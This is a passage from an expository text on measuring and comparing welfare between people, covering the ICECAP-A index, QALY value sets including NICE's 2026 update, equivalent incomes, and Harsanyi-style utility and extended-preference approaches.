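Each choice shows only which level a person prefers, so the researchers inferred the distances between levels from how often people made each choice. Their model treats choices as partly random. If people pick one level as best three times as often as another when both are available, the model places it ln 3, or about 1.1 units, higher. If they pick it nine times as often, the gap doubles to ln 9, or about 2.2 units. A respondent who always made the same choices would therefore reveal the order of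 her preferences but not the distances between them. Distinguishing a strong preference from unusually consistent answering requires further assumptions, and Flynn and colleagues adjusted for differences in consistency between respondents.

Finally, they rescaled the results so that a life with no capability in any respect scores 0 and a life with full capability in every respect scores 1.

| Capability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
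|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.0008 | 0.1013 | 0.1915 | 0.2221 |
| Attachment | −0.0239 | 0.0964 | 0.1890 | 0.2276 |
| Autonomy | 0.0063 | 0.0836 | 0.1560 | 0.1881 |
| Achievement | 0.0210 | 0.0909 | 0.1588 | 0.1811 |
| Enjoyment | −0.0026 | 0.0693 | 0.1540 | 0.1811 |

(Some of the lowest levels are slightly negative because only their sum has to be 0.)

Suppose Carla lives near her family and has all the love and support she could want, but little independence. She is at level 4 for attachment, 2 for autonomy and 3 for everything else. Her score is

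0.1915 + 0.2276 + 0.0836 + 0.1588 + 0.1540 = 0.8155

The steps near the bottom are the largest. For attachment, going from level 1 to level 2 adds 0.120, while going from level 3 to level 4 adds 0.039. The value of each step does not depend on the levels of the other four capabilities, because the survey could not detect such interactions. If Carla could enjoy herself only when she felt secure, her score would not reflect that.

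### What the two anchors provide

Because both ends of the ICECAP-A scale are fixed, officials can use it to compare levels and gains between people. This makes it far more useful to a government than an index that can only compare different situations for the same person. Even a prioritarian can use the scores, because zero has a specific meaning.

The anchors provide this comparability by stipulation. If Carla and her brother both had full capability, each would score 1, but their preferences don't show that they would be equally well off. Best-worst choices, like other choices, can't reveal Jevons's multiplier. Flynn and colleagues call the choice of anchors a normative decision. They chose not to put zero at death, where the QALY puts it, partly because they wanted to identify people in great need. They reason that a dead person has no capability, but that a living person with no capability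 is not necessarily in a state equivalent to death.

The QALY relies on a similar stipulation. Suppose one respondent's trade-off puts the value of a health state at 0.7 and another's puts it at 0.9. Averaging them to get 0.8 assumes that the difference between being dead and being in full health counts equally for both respondents. If it counted twice as much for the second, the average would be 0.83, and we can't tell from the interviews which figure is right. Robbins was willing to accept conventions of this kind, as long as economists stated them openly.

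### Fairness and the dissenter

The developers of the ICECAP-A don't claim that welfare consists in preference satisfaction. Cookson (2005), in *QALYs and the capability approach*, considered how health economists could apply Sen's ideas when nobody could yet measure or value capabilities directly. He thought ordinary preference-based methods, such as asking what people would pay, were feasible but problematic, because people adapt their preferences to their circumstances and construct them as they go. He proposed reinterpreting the QALY as a cardinal, interpersonally comparable index of the value of a person's capabilities, while admitting that the link between QALYs and capabilities is not straightforward. Flynn and colleagues adopt what they call "Cookson's compromise", which treats the population's choices as evidence of how valuable capabilities are. This resembles Hausman and McPherson's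 evidential use of preferences, except that the evidence about one person's life comes mostly from other people.

Another argument for common weights is fairness. Taxpayers fund the health service and any of them may need it, so it seems right for all of them to have a say in what counts as a benefit. Common weights also prevent patients from improving their chances of treatment by exaggerating how much they mind their symptoms.

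Defenders of population weights can also appeal to adaptation. In the ICECAP-A survey, lonelier respondents tended to care less about attachment and more about stability and autonomy. They may never have much wanted company, or they may have stopped wanting it because they couldn't have it. Flynn and colleagues point out that a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether the preferences or the loneliness came first. If lonely people have adapted, weighting their lives by their own preferences would understate what they lack.

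The objection is that a dissenter gets a score based on values she doesn't share. Suppose Carla moves to a distant city to live on her own terms, knowing she will see much less of the people she loves. Her attachment falls from level 4 to level 2 and her autonomy rises from 2 to 4. Her score falls from 0.8155 to 0.7888, so by the public's weights she is worse off. But Flynn and colleagues found two groups in their sample. The first, of 216 people, cared most about attachment, and the second, of 197, cared most about stability, with autonomy a close second. If we rescale the second group's weights to run from 0 to 1, the same move raises Carla's score by about 0.027, almost exactly as much as it falls on the official scale.

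The analysis may have been too weak to separate the two groups reliably, but the example doesn't require someone as eccentric as the grass-counter. Carla could agree with nearly half the sample and still get the wrong verdict on her move. Individualism and non-paternalism both rule this out. The weights also depend on the country. Rohrbach, Dingemans and colleagues developed a separate set for the Netherlands in *The ICEpop Capability Measure for Adults Instrument for Capabilities*, so the same answers can produce different scores in London and Rotterdam.

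The fairness argument is a good reason to use common weights when dividing a budget, but it doesn't show that the resulting score measures Carla's welfare. An official who relied on that score to tell her that her life had got worse would probably be mistaken.

### Patients or the public?

Even people who accept common weights disagree about whose preferences should determine them. The usual practice, in the UK and elsewhere, is to ask the general public to value hypothetical health states. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* contrasts this with the recommendation of Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency, which is to ask people to value the state they are in. The two methods give different values, and the size and direction of the difference vary between, for example, mental and physical health.

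When patients rate life with a disability higher than the public does, using the patients' values strengthens the case for keeping them alive but weakens the case for curing them. Suppose the public values life with some disability at 0.6, while people who have it value it at 0.8. A cure that lasts ten years is worth 4 QALYs by the public's values but only 2 by the patients'. A treatment that adds ten years of life with the disability is worth 6 QALYs by the public's values and 8 by the patients'.

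*The QALY is ableist* accepts that citizens should have some say in how a public health service spends its money, but objects to using their preferences to class some states as worse than being dead. Most members of the public have little or no experience of severe illness, and their answers don't match patients' assessments of their own lives. In the latest British value set, the worst state is valued at −0.567, so keeping someone alive in it for two years counts as a loss of 1.13 QALYs, even if she is glad to be alive. Like Carla, she is scored by other people's values, but her case is much more serious.

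Patients know more about their own condition, but they may have adapted to it, and some may have forgotten what full health was like. *Whom should we ask?* notes that experience can include a state someone used to be in, or a similar one, so members of the public may have relevant experience too. Whether the weights come from patients or the public, they are averages, and a patient may disagree with other patients as much as with the public.

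### New British values in 2026

Until 2026 NICE relied on values from interviews in the early 1990s. It had declined to use a set published for England in 2018 because independent reviewers had raised concerns about the data and the modelling. According to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new UK values.

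Usual activities and anxiety or depression now have more influence, and mobility and self-care have less. The value of the worst state has hardly changed from −0.594 in the old set. But according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, the new values are higher on average and closer together, especially for mild and moderate problems. As with the patients' values for disability, this makes extra years of life count for more and improvements in health count for less.

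Researchers at the University of Sheffield recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new values. For cancer medicines, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12%. For non-cancer medicines that improved quality of life without extending it, such as treatments for migraine and ulcerative colitis, the median QALY gain fell by 37% and the cost per QALY rose by 59%, enough to raise a cost of £20,000 per QALY to nearly £32,000. NICE cautions that the figures for this second group rest on only 11 results, and expects little effect on patients' access to these treatments, partly because a small price cut could offset much of the change. It also accepts that some disabled people may lose out.

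The official benefit of a colitis patient's treatment may have fallen by more than a third, even if she wants exactly what she wanted last year. This may be partly because the public's preferences have changed since the 1990s. But OHE warns that the questionnaire and the interview methods changed too, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to preferences.

OHE also points out that people in time trade-off interviews imagine their own health, whereas people in other surveys say how the health service should set its priorities. On end-of-life care, many people say the service should put improving patients' quality of life ahead of prolonging it, while the new values tend to favour treatments that prolong life. Anyone who defends population weights by arguing that taxpayers should decide how to spend their money has a reason to prefer the surveys about priorities, because the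 trade-off interviews cover only what people would want for themselves.

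## Comparing people through their equivalent incomes

The ICECAP-A allows comparisons between people because it applies the same weights to everyone, but as a result Carla's score falls after a move she wanted to make. The economists Marc Fleurbaey, Koen Decancq and Erik Schokkaert think we can compare two people without overriding their preferences, using only each person's own ranking of possible lives and an ethical judgement about which lives to use as a benchmark.

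Their preferred measure is equivalent income. We imagine that everything in a person's life except her income is at some reference level, such as good health, and ask what income would then make her life exactly as good, in her own eyes, as it is now. In symbols, if y is her income, b is the state of the rest of her life and r is the reference level, her equivalent income y* is the amount for which

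(y, b) ~ (y*, r)

where ~ means that she is indifferent between the two.

Suppose Ann earns €30,000 and is in poor health. She would give up €12,000 a year to be healthy, so a healthy life on €18,000 is exactly as good to her as the life she has. Bob is in the same poor health and earns €24,000, but he would give up only €3,000.

| | Income | Would give up to be healthy | Equivalent income (reference: good health) | Equivalent income (reference: present health) |
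|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | €30,000 | €12,000 | €18,000 | €30,000 |
| Bob | €24,000 | €3,000 | €21,000 | €24,000 |

With good health as the reference, Ann is worse off than Bob. With their present health as the reference, she is better off.

Whichever reference we choose, each person's equivalent income follows that person's own preferences. Suppose a clinic offered to cure Ann and Bob for €10,000 a year each. Ann would accept, because she would be healthy on €20,000, which is better than her present equivalent of €18,000. Bob would refuse, because he would be healthy on only €14,000, far below his present equivalent of €21,000. We also don't need to measure how strongly anyone feels to calculate these figures. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by a thousand, as in Jevons's example, would not change what she would give up to be healthy, so her equivalent income would still be €18,000.

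Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq, in *What good is happiness?*, argue that respecting people's judgements about their own lives means using their preferences rather than their satisfaction. Decancq and Schokkaert (2014), in *Beyond GDP*, give a case in which the two conflict. A woman from a rich family has always been healthy and expects a great deal from life. A man from a deprived family has done better than his parents and is more satisfied than she is, but both he and the woman would prefer her life to his. Ranking him as better off because he is more satisfied would contradict the preferences of both.

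### A way around Arrow's theorem

Equivalent incomes use only people's preference rankings, which Arrow proved are not enough for a reasonable method of social choice. They avoid his result by dropping one of the usual conditions, that comparisons take no account of how people rank situations other than the ones they are in. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, proves that any way of comparing people's situations must drop this condition if it follows each person's preferences and uses only the order of those preferences.

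Equivalent income follows each person's preferences, unlike an index with the same weights for everyone, and it uses only the order of those preferences, unlike a utilitarian comparison of amounts of utility. But to compare Ann with Bob, we have to know how Ann ranks her actual life against a healthy life on €18,000, which neither of them has.

Fleurbaey thinks this extra information is clearly relevant. Suppose one person would rather have an equal share of society's resources than what he has, while another prefers what she has to an equal share. He has arguably been treated less well than she has, but we can't make that argument without knowing how each of them ranks an equal share, which neither has received.

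### Choosing the reference

Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine which column of the table to use. Economists had the same problem with an older measure for things people buy. It is the least money a person would need, at a fixed set of prices, to be as well off as she is now. Critics objected that the comparison between two people could depend on which prices the economist chose. Fleurbaey accepts using such measures to compare people with different preferences only if someone can justify the comparison ethically.

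Decancq and Schokkaert give a reason for using good health as the reference level. They look for circumstances in which income alone could determine who is better off. It can't while Ann and Bob are ill, because Ann minds her illness more. But if both were perfectly healthy and Bob had more money, he could hardly claim to be worse off than Ann on the grounds that he cares less about health.

Using poor health as the reference has an odd result. Suppose Ann and Bob both recover, and Ann now earns €18,000 and Bob €21,000. Ann counts as having €30,000, because if she were ill she would need that much to be as well off as she is now. Bob counts as having €24,000. An official who wanted to reduce inequality would then have a reason to take money from Ann and give it to Bob, who is already richer and just as healthy. This seems to me a good reason to prefer good health as the reference, although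 someone who thinks Ann really gets more out of being healthy might disagree.

Other parts of life, such as leisure, have no obvious best level because people want different amounts. Adler and Decancq describe a proposal to use each person's own preferred amount, so that someone who loves her job does not count as deprived just because she works long hours. Education is harder still, because it has no natural upper limit and the best amount differs between people.

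The proposal to use each person's own best level also favours people who are hard to please. Suppose Owen would give up €2,000 a year for his football club to win the league, while Nadia, who has the same income and health, already has exactly the choir she wants. If the reference is whatever each of them would like best, Owen counts as €2,000 worse off than Nadia, and would count as even worse off if he also longed for the club to win the European Cup. This probably doesn't give him a claim on her income. An analyst could leave football out, but that would violate unrestrictedness.

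Adler and Decancq describe a measure that uses a fixed bundle of goods instead of money. A person's score is the fraction of the bundle that she would consider as good as her actual life, so she scores 0.5 if half the bundle would be just as good. Someone still has to choose the bundle, which might contain society's total resources or, in a study of poverty, the poverty threshold for each part of life.

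### Having more of everything and being worse off

In the original example, Ann is richer than Bob and no less healthy, but her equivalent income is lower when good health is the reference. Many people would say that someone with more of everything must be better off. Economists call this principle dominance, and Amartya Sen has defended it as something we can apply without agreeing on how to weigh different goods.

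Dominance conflicts with respect for preferences. Suppose we score health from 0 to 10, and each point is worth €3,000 a year to Ann and €750 to Bob. (These values fit the original example if both now score 6.) Each of the following comparisons then looks right.

| Better off | Worse off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ann with €31,000 and health 3 | Bob with €30,000 and health 2 | She has more of both |
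| Bob with €30,000 and health 2 | Bob with €21,000 and health 9 | He prefers it |
| Bob with €21,000 and health 9 | Ann with €20,000 and health 8 | He has more of both |
| Ann with €20,000 and health 8 | Ann with €31,000 and health 3 | She prefers it |

Together the rows form a circle, because they imply that Ann with €31,000 and health 3 is better off than herself. With health 10 as the reference, the equivalent incomes are €10,000 for Ann with health 3, €24,000 for Bob with health 2, €20,250 for Bob with health 9 and €14,000 for Ann with health 8. These figures agree with every row except the top one, where Ann has more money and better health than Bob but a much lower equivalent income.

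Fleurbaey proves that this is a general problem. We can respect preferences and also apply dominance across a range of situations only if everyone ranks those situations the same way. He also shows that if small changes in a person's goods never make her level of welfare jump, a measure that always obeys dominance must ignore preferences completely. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, had found a related conflict about redistribution. Suppose we approve every transfer from someone with more of all goods to someone with less, provided that the giver still ends up with more. If two people's preferences differ, we can alternate such transfers with changes that everyone prefers and return to the starting point, even though every step counted as an improvement.

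Fleurbaey explains the conflict by pointing out that a person can have plenty of everything in proportions that don't suit her. Ann, with €31,000 and health 3, would happily give up €11,000 for five more points of health, but Bob would refuse that exchange. As a compromise, Fleurbaey applies dominance only along the reference line, so that among people in perfect health, whoever has more money is better off.

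A preference-satisfaction theorist can accept this fairly easily, because on that theory having more is good for a person only if she prefers it, and how good it is also depends on her preferences. It may be harder to explain to Bob why Ann, who is richer and healthier than he is, has a stronger claim to help. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think dominance is still useful where we know little about people's preferences or shouldn't rely on them. Their example is the black market in kidneys, where they doubt that a welfare analysis should take account of poor people's willingness to sell.

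### Is this still a measure of welfare?

Some critics complain that equivalent income reduces everything to money. Decancq and Schokkaert reply that money is only the unit of measurement, and that each person decides how much the other parts of life are worth to them. This reply is fair, though limited. Ann's poor health, for example, lowers her equivalent income by €12,000 because good health is worth that much to her, regardless of what treatment costs.

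A more serious problem is that equal amounts of money may not represent equal welfare. Suppose Ann and Bob are both healthy and have €20,000 each. Their equivalent incomes are equal, but Ann may want many things she can't afford, while Bob has nearly everything he wants. We can't tell from their rankings whether they are equally well off, because we still can't measure Jevons's multiplier. We can compare them by equivalent income only because we have decided to treat healthy people with the same income as equally well off.

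Decancq and Schokkaert would not regard this as a failure, because they see choosing a measure of wellbeing as an ethical and political matter. For them, calling Ann better off than Bob means that someone who cares about inequality would be justified in supporting redistribution from her to him. A government could reasonably want to know that. But a preference-satisfaction theorist who wants to know whose life is going better is asking a different question, since two people could have equal claims to public money without their lives going equally well.

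Comparing gains requires a further judgement. An increase from €10,000 to €11,000 and one from €50,000 to €51,000 are the same size in euros, but if we used the logarithm of equivalent income, every person would keep the same place in the ranking and the gain at the bottom would be nearly five times as large. Adler and Decancq say that whoever chooses the scale has to make a normative judgement about differences as well as levels. (Choices between gambles might provide a scale of another kind.)

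Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson found in 1988 that adding up money measures like this one can also count against helping the poor. Suppose Ann would give up 40% of her income to be healthy and Bob 12.5%, whatever they earned, and that Ann earns only €20,000 while Bob still earns €24,000. Their equivalent incomes are €12,000 and €21,000. Moving €1,000 from Bob to Ann raises hers by €600 and lowers his by €875, so the total falls. Even the sum of the square roots falls, from 254.5 to 254.1, so a prioritarian who used it would oppose the transfer, although Ann is poorer than Bob and equally ill.

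Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that economists should not base social welfare on such measures. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet instead took the result as a reason to give absolute priority to the worst off, as maximin does. Adler and Decancq also report the reply that some transfers from rich to poor may not be worth making, since the recipient may get much less out of the money than the giver loses. But in this example "less" means less in euros of equivalent income, and we can't tell from Ann's and Bob's preferences whether those euros are worth the same to both of them.

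### Equivalent incomes in 18 European countries

Decancq and Schokkaert used European Social Survey data from 2008 and 2010 to calculate equivalent incomes for people in 18 countries. Besides income, they included health, unemployment, how often people met friends, relatives or colleagues, and how safe they felt walking alone after dark. The reference was the best answer to each question, such as "very good" health and meeting people every day.

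The survey hadn't asked how much income people would give up for these things, so Decancq and Schokkaert inferred it from how satisfied people were with their lives. They pooled about 52,000 observations and estimated how satisfaction changed with each part of life, taking account of characteristics such as age and education that might affect people's expectations. For men over 48 without higher education, the coefficient was 0.375 for the logarithm of income and −0.820 for being unemployed. If such a man is unemployed but everything else in his life is at the reference level, his equivalent income is

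y* = y × e^(−0.820/0.375) ≈ 0.11 × y

so an income of €20,000 counts as about €2,250. For an otherwise similar woman, it counts as about €4,800, because the survey answers suggest that unemployment matters less to women and income slightly more.

The table shows the averages for some of the countries in 2008, in international dollars at 2005 prices, with each country's rank among the 18.

| Country | Income | Equivalent income | Rank by income | Rank by equivalent income | Rank by life satisfaction |
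|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 43,027 | 11,773 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 31,789 | 5,090 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Denmark | 29,171 | 8,291 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 28,933 | 3,435 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Greece | 21,938 | 3,476 | 13 | 10 | 16 |
| Russia | 14,367 | 827 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Hungary | 13,887 | 891 | 18 | 17 | 18 |

Hungary ranked last by income and life satisfaction, but Russia ranked last by equivalent income. Greeks were among the least satisfied respondents, yet Greece ranked tenth by equivalent income, largely because its respondents reported the best health. Germany and the Netherlands dropped in the ranking because of poor self-rated health. Decancq and Schokkaert cite evidence that Germans and Dutch people rate their health as worse than it is by objective measures, so part of the drop may reflect how they answer questions.

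Inequality was much greater in equivalent incomes than in incomes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 for income and from 0.62 to 0.76 for equivalent income. Decancq and Schokkaert say this is because people with low incomes also tend to have worse health and fewer social contacts. That is probably part of the explanation, but the formula would have produced some increase even if rich and poor were equally likely to be ill, because it multiplies each person's income by a fraction for every shortfall.

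The figures are hard to believe. For the older men without higher education, the coefficients imply that moving from "good" to "very good" health is worth 78% of income. Few men on €20,000 would choose to live on €4,400 for that improvement. Gloomy people may rate both their health and their lives low, which would make health look more important than it is. The survey did not follow the same people over time, so the researchers could not correct for temperament. Decancq and Schokkaert themselves warn that the method tends to give too much weight to subjective answers like these.

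Their weights also differ only between broad groups defined by sex, age and higher education, so an older man who cares little about his health gets the same weight on it as another in his group who cares a great deal. *Does going beyond income make a difference?*, a study of the European Union from 2007 to 2011, again pools preferences by estimating a single set for a "representative EU citizen". These applications therefore don't satisfy individualism, although equivalent income can in theory.

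National averages can't show which individuals are worst off. In *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (2015), Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert compared people within Russia, using a survey that followed respondents from 1995 to 2003. They found that the people who counted as worst off differed depending on whether they used household spending, subjective wellbeing or equivalent income, so a government's choice of measure could change who receives help.

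### Asking for the figure directly

Researchers can estimate equivalent incomes without life satisfaction data by asking people to compare their own lives with hypothetical ones. *Measuring multidimensional well-being when preferences differ* (Burone and Decancq, 2023) uses a series of such choices, each based on the respondent's earlier answers. Ann might first compare her present life with a healthy life on €15,000 and choose her present life. If she then prefers a healthy life on €22,500, her equivalent income lies between those amounts, and the next question can offer €18,750. A few more answers would bring the estimate close to €18,000, and the researchers wouldn't have to assume that she has the same weights as other people of her age and sex.

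Burone and Decancq also allow for incomplete preferences. Ann may be unable to say whether a healthy life on €17,000, or on €19,000, would be better or worse than her own, perhaps because she has been ill for so long that she can hardly imagine being well. Her equivalent income is then a range. If it runs from €16,000 to €20,000 and Bob's runs from €20,500 to €21,500, she is still worse off than he is when good health is the reference. If the ranges overlap, their preferences may not determine who is worse off, even when everyone agrees on the reference.

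## Comparing people through choices under risk and extended preferences

Equivalent incomes show who is worse off once we have chosen a reference, but the size of a gain depends on a further judgement. Choices between gambles might help us measure that size, since the risk a person will take to get something shows a good deal about how much she wants it.

### From lotteries to numbers

Suppose Maya would rather live on the coast than in a town, and would rather live in a town than in a suburb. This ranking does not show whether the town is nearly as good for her as the coast or hardly better than the suburb. To find out more, a researcher can offer her a choice between a home in the town and a lottery that gives her a home on the coast with probability p, and otherwise one in the suburb. If p is 0.9 she takes the lottery, and if it is 0.5 she takes the town. At 0.7 she finds the two equally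 good. If we give the suburb a utility of 0 and the coast a utility of 1, the town's utility must be

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The researcher can assign utilities to other homes in the same way. If Maya finds a village exactly as good as an even chance of the town or the suburb, the village's utility is 0.35.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this works for anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, because such a person ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, point out that the axioms also amount to assumptions about welfare. Completeness means Maya can compare any two homes or lotteries. Continuity means nothing is infinitely more valuable to her than anything else. Independence means that if she prefers the town to the village, she also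 prefers an even chance of the coast or the town to an even chance of the coast or the village. People often violate these axioms. In experiments, their answers about different gambles can imply different utilities for the same outcome, so Maya's 0.7 might have been 0.6 if the researcher had offered her another lottery.

If she does satisfy the axioms, her choices rule out most relabellings of the scale. Squaring the numbers would lower the town to 0.49 and leave the lottery at 0.7, wrongly implying that she prefers the lottery. But setting the suburb at 20 and the coast at 60 puts the town at 48, which fits her choices just as well as the original numbers. The scale is therefore cardinal, and we have to pick its zero and unit.

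### Welfare or caution?

On Maya's scale, moving from the suburb to the town is more than twice as big a step as moving from the town to the coast. This may be because the town's benefit to her is much closer to the coast's than to the suburb's. Or its benefit may be only halfway between theirs, and the scale places the town higher because she hates gambling with her home.

Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, shows how general this ambiguity is. If someone turns down 50-50 bets to win or lose the same amount of money, her utility curve flattens as her wealth rises. At least four explanations fit her choices.

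| What an extra pound adds to her welfare as she gets richer | Her attitude to risk in welfare |
|---|---|
| The same amount | Averse |
| Less and less | Neutral |
| Slightly less | Slightly averse |
| More and more | Strongly averse |

On this account, utility is a mixture of welfare and attitude to risk. Suppose the attitude is constant, meaning that if an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4. Dietrich proves that welfare W and utility U are then related by

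W = ln(ρU + 1) / ρ

where ρ is negative for someone averse to risk in welfare and positive for someone who likes it. When ρ is 0, W is simply U. If Maya's ρ is about −0.82, the town lies exactly halfway between the suburb and the coast. If it is 1, the town is 77% of the way up. Her choices between homes and lotteries do not tell us which.

Harsanyi recognised no separate attitude to risk. He thought people avoid risky bets only because each extra pound does them less good than the last, so their utilities, suitably scaled, measure their welfare. This mattered to him because of a theorem he published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms, that society's ranking does too, and that society favours any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. It follows that society must rank lotteries by a sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi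 took this as a proof of utilitarianism.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown only that society should add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which need not be amounts of welfare. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish this technical complaint from the classic ethical objections to utilitarianism, since even a committed utilitarian could make it. If the town is really halfway between the suburb and the coast in welfare for Maya, adding up utilities counts her move from suburb to town as 0.7 and her equally valuable move from town to coast as 0.3, which gives extra weight to gains at the bottom. Dietrich observes that if everyone is equally averse to risk in welfare, Harsanyi turns out to be a prioritarian. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) also objects that someone acting for a whole society should be more careful than someone risking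 only her own welfare. Harsanyi's approach, as the paper reads it, does not allow this.

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in welfare to be twice as big as another. On her view, words like "well-being" were indeterminate between several scales, so Harsanyi was entitled to pick one, and there was no precise older quantity that he could have confused with utility.

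Preference-satisfaction theorists have a particular reason to welcome this reply, because choices under risk at least express preferences, and it is not obvious what else in the theory could determine the size of a gain. But if Maya says that the town is halfway up and that she can't bear to gamble with where she lives, what she says seems to make sense. Some measurement theorists therefore start from judgements about differences, such as whether one change is at least as good for a person as another. People could report these judgements, but their choices alone do not fully reveal them.

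Dietrich instead tries to separate welfare from caution using choices alone. He assumes that a person's attitude to risk is constant and that situations exist at every level of welfare, however good or bad. If her utility then has a ceiling but no floor, each further gain in welfare must add less to it, so she is averse to risk in welfare, and the height of the ceiling determines ρ. In one standard model of choice under risk, people's willingness to risk a given fraction of their wealth does not depend on how rich they are. Under Dietrich's assumptions, welfare in this model rises with the logarithm of wealth, however cautious the person is. Both a cautious person and a bold one would gain as much from going from £20,000 to £40,000 as from going from £40,000 to £80,000.

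This is an elegant way to filter out caution, but it relies on situations far better and worse than any a survey could sensibly describe. A researcher can't tell from three homes and a village whether Maya's utility has a ceiling, so they would have to assume a formula for the rest of the curve, and the answer would depend largely on that formula.

### Choosing a common scale

Suppose a housing policy would raise Maya's utility by 0.7 by moving her from the suburb to the town, and lower her neighbour Jonas's utility by 0.4. We can't yet tell whether the total rises, because each person's utility is measured on a separate scale, as Erik's and Sophie's were, and the units are unrelated. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help, because it shows that some set of scales will give the right sum but doesn't identify which.

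Adler and Decancq write the welfare of someone with a given set of preferences as

w = s × u + t

where u is her utility and s and t are scaling factors. Comparing Maya's gain with Jonas's loss requires a ratio between their values of s, and comparing their levels requires t as well. If two people have the same preferences, including the same preferences between lotteries, Adler and Decancq give them the same s and t. Two people whose preferences and circumstances are identical are then equally well off. This is hard for a preference-satisfaction theorist to deny. Jevons's multiplier concerned hidden amounts of feeling, and on this theory feelings matter only so far as people have preferences about them. But the principle says nothing about two people who want different things.

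The simplest answer is the zero-one rule, which sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. It looks fair because everyone's scale has the same length. Suppose a council must choose between two bus timetables. The first lets Farah get to the hospital for dialysis. The second doesn't, but it gets two commuters home ten minutes earlier. If these are the only outcomes, each person's preferred timetable scores 1 and the other 0. The second timetable wins by 2 to 1, although Farah has much more at stake than both commuters together.

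A defender of the rule can reply that the end points should be the best and worst lives anyone could lead. Ten minutes would then be a tiny fraction of a commuter's scale, and dialysis a large part of Farah's. This solves the bus problem, but it makes people's scores depend on which extreme lives are on the list. Suppose Owen's present life, in poor health, scores 0.6 and a healthy life scores 1, so a cure is worth 0.4 to him. He then reads about immortality and decides that a healthy life of normal length is as good as an even chance of living for ever or leading the worst life on the list. If we add immortality to the list, a healthy life falls to 0.5, his present life falls to 0.3, and the cure is worth only 0.2. His claim to treatment has halved, even though he wants to be healthy as much as he did before.

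To say that the rule exaggerates the interests of an ascetic who cares only mildly about anything, we need some other way to compare how much people care. In a related argument from 1995, Daniel Hausman held that if welfare is preference satisfaction, we can compare two people only by how far up their own rankings they are, which leads to the zero-one rule. He found the results unacceptable as comparisons of welfare and took this as a reason to reject the theory.

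Other rules use different fixed points. Adler suggests finding one very good and one very bad set of circumstances in which people are equally well off whatever their preferences, and using those to fix everyone's scale. Dietrich sets welfare to 0 at a reference point such as the poverty line, and the benefit of a small improvement there to 1. He argues that everyone in misery is in much the same position, and that a taste for Bach or Beethoven starts to matter only once people have met their basic needs. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) choose a scale on which moving money from a rich person to a poor one always raises total welfare.

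These rules avoid the result with the buses, but people's preferences do not support any of them over the others. Two equally poor people can want very different things, and someone might say that a monk with £5,000 a year is far better off than a gambler with the same amount. The rules make comparison possible by stipulating where people are equally well off, as the fixed end points of the ICECAP-A do. Fleurbaey and Zuber's version also builds in the conclusion about redistribution that one might have hoped to test.

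### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. To choose between two societies, the observer has to compare being one person with being another. If ordinary people also have preferences between being one person and being another, those preferences might provide the missing comparisons of welfare between people.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate extended preferences with two diners. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also have an extended preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Such a preference ranks one person's situation against another's, so it has the right form for comparing levels of welfare. Extended preferences between lotteries could also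 give the sizes of differences in welfare.

Greaves and Lederman argue that people can have such preferences even if Makena could not possibly be Laurence. They use an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a madman named Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume, though he may know that the man called Heimson is not. People can have beliefs about who they are besides their beliefs about the world, and they can have preferences of the same kind. Makena does not have to be unsure who she is to have such a preference, just as someone who knows that she will stay ill can still prefer to be well.

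The harder problem is that people's extended preferences may differ. One person might prefer an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi held that each person's genes and upbringing cause these preferences. He thought that if we described each life more fully, including the causes of the tastes that go with it, everyone would rank the lives in the same way.

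John Broome showed in 1998 why this does not follow. In Greaves and Lederman's version of his example, Olga values understanding above money and prefers an academic's life, while Neil prefers a banker's. Suppose we add to each life the tastes that suit it and the upbringing that produced them. Olga still prefers the academic's life, because her own upbringing has left her with little regard for a life spent valuing and earning a high salary. Neil likewise has little regard for the academic's life. Broome seems clearly right that describing the causes of their preferences more fully does not undo the effect of those causes.

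Adler's revision of Harsanyi's approach does not require agreement. He imagines an ethical deliberator who ranks combinations of circumstances and preferences. When comparing two lives with the same preferences, the deliberator must defer to those preferences, even about lotteries. The deliberator must also be neutral about risk in welfare, which settles Maya's case in Harsanyi's favour. The deliberator then has only to choose the scaling factors. The deliberator's comparison of Olga's life with Neil's is a judgement about who is better off, and Adler does not claim that it is a preference.

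Greaves and Lederman object that this abandons the original aim of deriving the comparisons from preferences. If Makena merely believes that she is better off than Laurence, we can ask what makes her belief true. A government could still use Adler's method if it took responsibility for the scaling factors, but another deliberator could choose different ones without being mistaken about what people prefer.

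### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

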